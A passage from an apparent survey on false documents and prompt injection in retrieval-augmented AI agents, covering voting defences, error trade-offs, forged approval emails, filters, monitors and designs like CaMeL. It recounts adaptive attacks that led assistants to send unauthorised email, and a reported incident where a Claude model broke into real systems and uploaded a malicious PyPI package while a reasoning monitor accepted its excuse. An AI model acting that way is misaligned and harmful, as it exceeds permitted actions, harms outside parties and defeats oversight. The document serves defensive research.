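where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. With ten passages taken in pairs, there are 45 combinations. Two poisoned passages leave 28 clean pairs, which is a majority, but three leave only 21. Tan and colleagues report 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate on MS MARCO with a fifth of the passages poisoned. Their guarantee limits how far the poisoned passages can move the combined vector. It doesn't certify the answer itself, which could change even after a small move.

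### Rejecting a true correction

Suppose the manufacturer really extends the drill's warranty from two years to three. A model that has learned to discount its context may reject the announcement because it contradicts the model's training data. This error is as bad for the customer as accepting the false page, and a test that includes only false pages won't detect it.

The cost depends on how often documents are right when they disagree with the model. Call this share ρ. Suppose the model follows the document with probability a when the document is right and b when it's wrong. Then, if one of the two is always right, the model errs in

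ρ(1 − a) + (1 − ρ)b

of these conflicts. Suppose 90% of conflicting documents are right, a is 0.9 and b is 0.6. The model errs in 15% of cases. If training makes it more suspicious of everything, a might fall to 0.6 and b to 0.3. The attack success rate halves, which would look like progress in most of the studies of false documents, but total errors rise to 39%. Training helps reliably only if it lowers b without lowering a much.

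In 2024, Wang and colleagues measured ρ for ordinary search results. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1,000 questions, each with ten passages from Google, and its memory conflicted with the documents in 19.2% of cases. The documents were right in 52.6% of the conflicts and the model in 47.4%, so always trusting either side would be wrong in about half of them. The documents are surely right much more often when the conflict is about events after a model's training ended, as GPT-4o's poor recall of news in ClashEval suggests.

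Few studies directly measure how often models reject true documents, but several have found related errors. ClashEval's correction for overtrusting documents also made GPT-4o reject far more correct ones. In a 2026 test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in most cases after researchers removed the false pages.

The source-label study, also from 2026, contains a clearer case. Official figures with high-trust labels backed a true claim about deportations, and the 4-billion-parameter model rated the claim "supported" with 95% confidence. When Su and colleagues changed the labels to low trust, the model rated the same figures "insufficient" in all five training runs. In the main test, about 5% of the model's confident verdicts switched from a definite verdict to "insufficient" in this way. Not all of those verdicts were correct to begin with, so this is an upper limit on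 how often a low-trust label made the model abandon a true conclusion.

Suspicion doesn't always make a model less accurate when passages are true. FutureBench's warning about misleading passages barely affected accuracy in that case. TRACER rewards a model for accepting good corrections as well as for resisting bad ones, but its training was mostly on maths, where a model can check the evidence for itself.

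Voting doesn't rely on the model's memory, so it avoids one source of resistance to corrections. Without documents, Mistral-7B answered only 8% of Xiang and colleagues' news questions correctly, so nearly all of RobustRAG's 71% came from the pages. But voting favours the answer most pages give, and a correction usually starts on one page. On the day the manufacturer announces a three-year warranty, seven older pages may still list two years. Voting would then reject the manufacturer's answer for the same reason it protects the customer from two planted pages. ReliabilityRAG can weight documents, for instance by how many other pages link to them, which would help if the manufacturer's site had a high weight. Its rank-based version uses rank only to break ties, so it would still follow the older pages.

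### How far behind is this research?

Research on false documents is less developed than research on planted instructions, mainly because its training studies use smaller models. Jiang and colleagues' fine-tuned models, Su and colleagues' fact-checkers and TRACER all have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Developers have trained open models with 27 and 70 billion parameters to resist planted instructions, and OpenAI has done the same with GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.6. Astute RAG used leading commercial models of its time, but prompted them rather than training them.

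The attacks are also weaker. Jiang and colleagues had one model write false documents from set prompts and didn't revise them to get past ReliableRAG. Su and colleagues tested changes to labels that the model had not seen in training, which is a useful check, but they didn't search for the worst change. The trained defences in this field may prove as fragile against an adaptive attacker as StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and the filters of Munir and colleagues did. RobustRAG is the exception, because its guarantee covers every attacker within its limits. The guarantee also covers instructions planted in the passages, and none of the methods that train models against planted instructions offers a comparable one.

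The difference is greatest in released models. OpenAI and Anthropic describe how they train models to resist planted instructions, and they publish success rates for attacks meant to cause harmful actions. They give no similar account for false statements, and GPT-Red's training excluded some false statements. Released models may still have learned to discount some of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recognised that planted pages might be part of a campaign, which could come from training aimed at false claims or from better general reasoning.

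## What can no model settle from the text alone?

RobustRAG's guarantee holds only if the attacker wrote few of the retrieved passages, and the passages don't indicate who wrote them. Every defence that relies on reading the text similarly depends on something the text doesn't show. Better training can fix an error when the context contains enough information to determine the right answer, but otherwise even a perfectly trained model will sometimes be wrong.

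### Two worlds, one page

Suppose the drill is new, and only one of the ten retrieved pages mentions its warranty, listing it as ninety days. An honest reviewer could have written that page about a drill with a ninety-day warranty, or an attacker could have written the same words about a drill with a two-year warranty. The context is identical in both cases, so a model that knows nothing else about the drill must give the same answer in both or, if it chooses partly at random, give each possible answer with the same probability in both.

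Let p be the probability that such a page is false, and let a be the probability that the model accepts its claim. The model errs when it accepts a false claim or rejects a true one, so its error rate is

p·a + (1 − p)(1 − a).

The probability of error changes linearly as a goes from 0 to 1, so its lowest value is at one end. A model that always accepts the claim errs with probability p, and one that always rejects it errs with probability 1 − p. No model can have an error probability lower than the smaller of these two.

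If 5% of such pages are false, the best policy is to believe them all and be wrong 5% of the time. If attackers write so many pages that 60% are false, the best policy is to reject them all and be wrong 40% of the time. Attackers can therefore raise the minimum error rate by writing more pages, without making any of them more convincing. The formula also overstates the model's success, because it counts rejecting a false page as a success even though the customer still doesn't learn the true term.

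The model can avoid choosing by replying that it found a figure of ninety days on one page and no confirmation of it. This reply is accurate whether or not that figure is correct. The customer still has to find out the answer, which is reasonable if they can easily ask the manufacturer.

### What breaks the tie

Prior knowledge lowers the minimum error rate. Suppose 1,000 pages each give some drill's warranty as ninety days, but 50 of them are false and the true term is two years. Suppose also that the model remembers a two-year term for 80% of the drills that have one, and wrongly remembers one for 2% of the drills with a ninety-day term. It remembers two years for 40 of the false pages and 19 of the 950 true ones. If it rejects a page whenever it remembers two years, it wrongly rejects those 19 true pages and wrongly accepts the other 10 false ones, so its error rate falls from 5% to 2.9%.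 For drills released last week, the model has no such memory and the rate stays at 5%.

Another source helps in the same way, provided the attacker didn't write it. Ten pages that agree are little better evidence than one if the same person wrote them all, as happened with the invented Apollo-9 fitness tracker. Searching further helps when it finds a page whose content would differ depending on whether the claim is true, such as the manufacturer's warranty terms. But the model has to do the search, and in the tests with invented worlds and brands, agents seldom looked for independent evidence.

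Models could have avoided most of the errors that researchers have measured. GPT-5.5, for example, had already learned the correct answers to the questions that outdated medical documents led it to get wrong. The limit on what a model can settle from the text alone matters most for obscure, new or private facts, which are also the ones people most need retrieval for.

### Who approved the refund?

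A similar argument applies to instructions. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email whose sender asks for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. An assistant that handles refunds should pay only if the approval is real. The email reads the same either way, so the assistant can't tell from the text alone whether the department head approved the refund.

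They prove a simple theorem about such cases. Suppose an action is appropriate in one state of the world and serves an attacker in another, and the agent observes the same things in both. If the agent acts with probability q, it carries out the attack with probability q and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − q. These add up to 1, so at least one error has a probability of at least 50%. How often such pairs of states occur depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker can fake, which the theorem doesn't cover. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect the problem to grow as agents work with less supervision.

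Perfectly separating instructions from data would not solve this problem, because the claim of approval is a statement of fact rather than an instruction. An agent that ignored everything in its data would be safe from false approvals, but it would also ignore real ones.

To test how models handle such claims, the researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, and in the other it said only that an automated reply would be fine. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama-3.3-70B sent a reply to 54.0% of the emails with the claim and 49.8% of those without it. Meta-SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to ignore planted instructions, replied to 88.2% and 85.1%. Because the false claim made little difference, the main failure in both models was ignoring the limits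 of the user's request, which they could read.

Planted emails worked far more often when the attacker could revise them. In 150 scenarios, an attacking model rewrote its email up to 15 times in each of three runs against an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share of scenarios in which the assistant sent an unauthorised email rose from 0.67% to 96.7%. Most often, the attacker forged an earlier message from the user and quoted it in the email. Without further changes, the best of these emails also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. The assistant could have stopped such attacks by accepting permission only from the user's direct messages, but then it couldn't have acted on genuine approval given by email.

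Information from outside the email helps. In another test, the user delegated one kind of task, and a colleague later asked for something beyond it. Without a history of earlier requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did what the colleague asked 29.9% of the time. After seeing up to ten legitimate requests, which indicated what the user had meant to delegate, it did so 7.0% of the time. The improvement was smaller for Gemini 3 Pro (32.2% to 24.2%) and GPT-5.4 (36.2% to 24.5%).

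A clear rule from the user helped even more. When a colleague's email combined an authorised task with a request to write to an outsider, GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 34%. After the user said that external messages needed their approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and 0% for GPT-5.4.

Training against planted instructions usually depends on a prior decision about which text has authority. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SecOPD, like Meta-SecAlign, can't secure an agent that has to work out from context which text to trust.

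### When the trusted text is wrong

Even a correct signal about who wrote a text doesn't guarantee that the text is true. The drill shop's developer might copy an old warranty term into the assistant's standing instructions. The mistake would then have the highest rank in the context, above a customer's photograph of the current warranty card.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four much more serious incidents during security tests of Claude models. The models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden text. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave them access, and they broke into real systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public store of Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it.

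Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the internet was real. When Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each tool output on its own, they judged 79% to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic also replayed the moment before the model committed to the upload and added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details. With these signs added, the model noted that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment about as often.

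In every replay, a single unambiguous line saying that the server was live on the public internet stopped the upload by its original route, though in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The line contradicted the prompt and appeared in a tool output, which has the lowest rank in the instruction hierarchy. If the model had ranked facts by source as strictly as it is meant to rank instructions, it would have disregarded the line. The instruction hierarchy is therefore a poor guide to which sources a model should believe.

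The false prompt was not the only cause. Anthropic blames biased reasoning and recklessness, and the context contained evidence that the model could have used to detect the falsehood. Newer models did better in a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. No prompt stated which systems the model was allowed to attack. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead with it much less often.

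### Will the problem ever be solved?

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field such as a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the typed text, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the tokens before it.

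He describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its privileges by someone who doesn't have them. Programmers can repair ordinary confused deputies, but with language models, he thinks they can only make such tricks less likely to work and less damaging. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests it may not be a good use for a language model.

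OpenAI reached a similar conclusion the same month, saying that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to disappear completely. It still expected the risk to keep falling as it found and fixed attacks. It hopes people will eventually trust its agent as they would a capable colleague who is careful about security.

Other researchers and developers think that models themselves can become reliable enough. Peng and colleagues present SecOPD's results as a challenge to the view that "you cannot rely on the model to be secure", although they don't claim to have solved the problem. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published with the earlier Opus 4.5, said that the problem was far from solved but set the goal of agents that can do high-value tasks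 without significant risk from prompt injection. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) takes a middle position in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, where he considers prevention impossible in general but sees rapid improvement in specific cases.

The two sides disagree less than these statements suggest, because "never fully solved" is compatible with "rarely succeeds". Whether a low success rate is good enough depends on what an attacker gains from one success and how many attempts they can make. More failures are acceptable in an assistant that gives shopping advice than in one with access to a company's bank account. The low rates were also measured against particular attackers, and within about two months a better-trained attacker broke Opus 5 in most attempts.

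The pessimists make two arguments, and only David C's point about tokens depends on the architecture of current models. Designs that label the source of every token already weaken that point somewhat, and future ones may do better. The argument about the refund would apply to any model. Human employees also pay false invoices, so companies require a second signature or a phone call to a known number, which adds information that the invoice lacks.

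### Marking and filtering the documents

A system can add information about where a document came from, such as a cryptographic signature proving that the manufacturer published a page. The signature identifies who is making a claim, but the model still has to judge whether the claim is true and current.

The search step can also use such information when it ranks pages. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a reliability score for its type of source:

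score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s).

One test weighted documents by source type, with the weight λ set to 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. In a collection of 120 health documents, ten of them planted, the weighting reduced the planted share of the top five results only from 32% to 28%, and the share rose for two of the ten questions. The test was small, and it was also easy because all the planted documents carried honest labels such as "AI-generated". An attacker who can fake a label with a higher λ avoids the penalty.

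Other filters check a document's wording. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that passages from the PoisonedRAG attack repeat words from the question and the false answer unusually often. The paper's filter has a small model answer the question from each passage, counts how often the passage uses words related to the question or that answer, and divides by the number of different words in the passage. It discards passages that score high. This can catch clumsy attacks, but if someone copied a genuine product page and changed only the warranty term, the score would be almost the same as the original's.

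Munir and colleagues added a check to their filters that relies on a model's own answers. It keeps any document that the model can't judge confidently, so the false page about an obscure drill would stay in the context. Running the check on every question also added 16 to 19 seconds to each reply.

Filters can use relevance to catch planted instructions, since an order to visit a rival shop has little to do with how long a warranty lasts. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) keeps only the sentences closest in meaning to the question and to one another. On long documents, fixed attacks succeeded at most 3.31% of the time, but the rate rose to 23.2% against an attacker who knew the method and all its settings. The filter is not meant to stop false statements. Phan and colleagues point out that poisoned passages are on topic by design. A false claim that "the warranty lasts ninety days" is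 highly relevant to a question about the warranty's length.

### Detectors that share the model's blind spots

Attackers who adapt have broken many detectors of planted instructions, and some attacks contain little for a detector to find. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran two versions of Prompt Guard, a detector from Meta, on their paired emails. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails in each pair apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector could probably learn to spot claims of permission, since the wording differs, but it still couldn't tell from the email which claims were true.

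Some systems rely on the model to report anything suspicious, and training a model to ignore planted instructions may make it worse at this. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told models to summarise emails and flag attacks, Llama-3.3-70B flagged 89.8% of the planted instructions, while Meta-SecAlign, which is trained to ignore such instructions, flagged 54.6%. Neither model obeyed any of them.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also repeat the model's mistakes. When Anthropic tested such a monitor on the records of the 2026 incidents, the monitor missed the one involving Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. Another Anthropic monitor, which blocks actions while the model is working, reliably caught the behaviour.

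### Limiting what the agent can do

The safest protections against planted instructions don't depend on recognising them. David C recommends fixed limits on a system's actions, enforced by ordinary software. He also endorses a rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading a stranger's web page, the drill shop's assistant could do only what the shop would let a stranger do. It could look up opening hours, for example, but not issue a refund.

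CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), sets more detailed limits. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which can't use tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values such as a date or a price. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and blocks steps that break a security policy. For example, it could block a step that would send a private file to an address that came from a web page. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft's FIDES also tracks the flow of information to block planted instructions by fixed rules.

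In such a system, a planted sentence can't add a step to the program, even if the second model treats it as genuine. But the second model still extracts the facts from the page, so it would return "ninety days" as the warranty term. The software would pass that value on to the customer because it breaks no policy. Fixing the steps in advance also makes the agent less useful when the right next step depends on what it reads, as with a repair guide or an emailed approval.

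An agent can instead ask the user before it acts. ChatGPT Atlas asks for confirmation before steps such as making a purchase or sending an email, and OpenAI advises people to keep the agent logged out of websites when the task doesn't need an account. Confirmation works well for authorisation if users read the request before approving it, because they usually know whether they meant to resign or pay a bill. It doesn't help with the warranty, because the customer who asked about it doesn't know how long it lasts.
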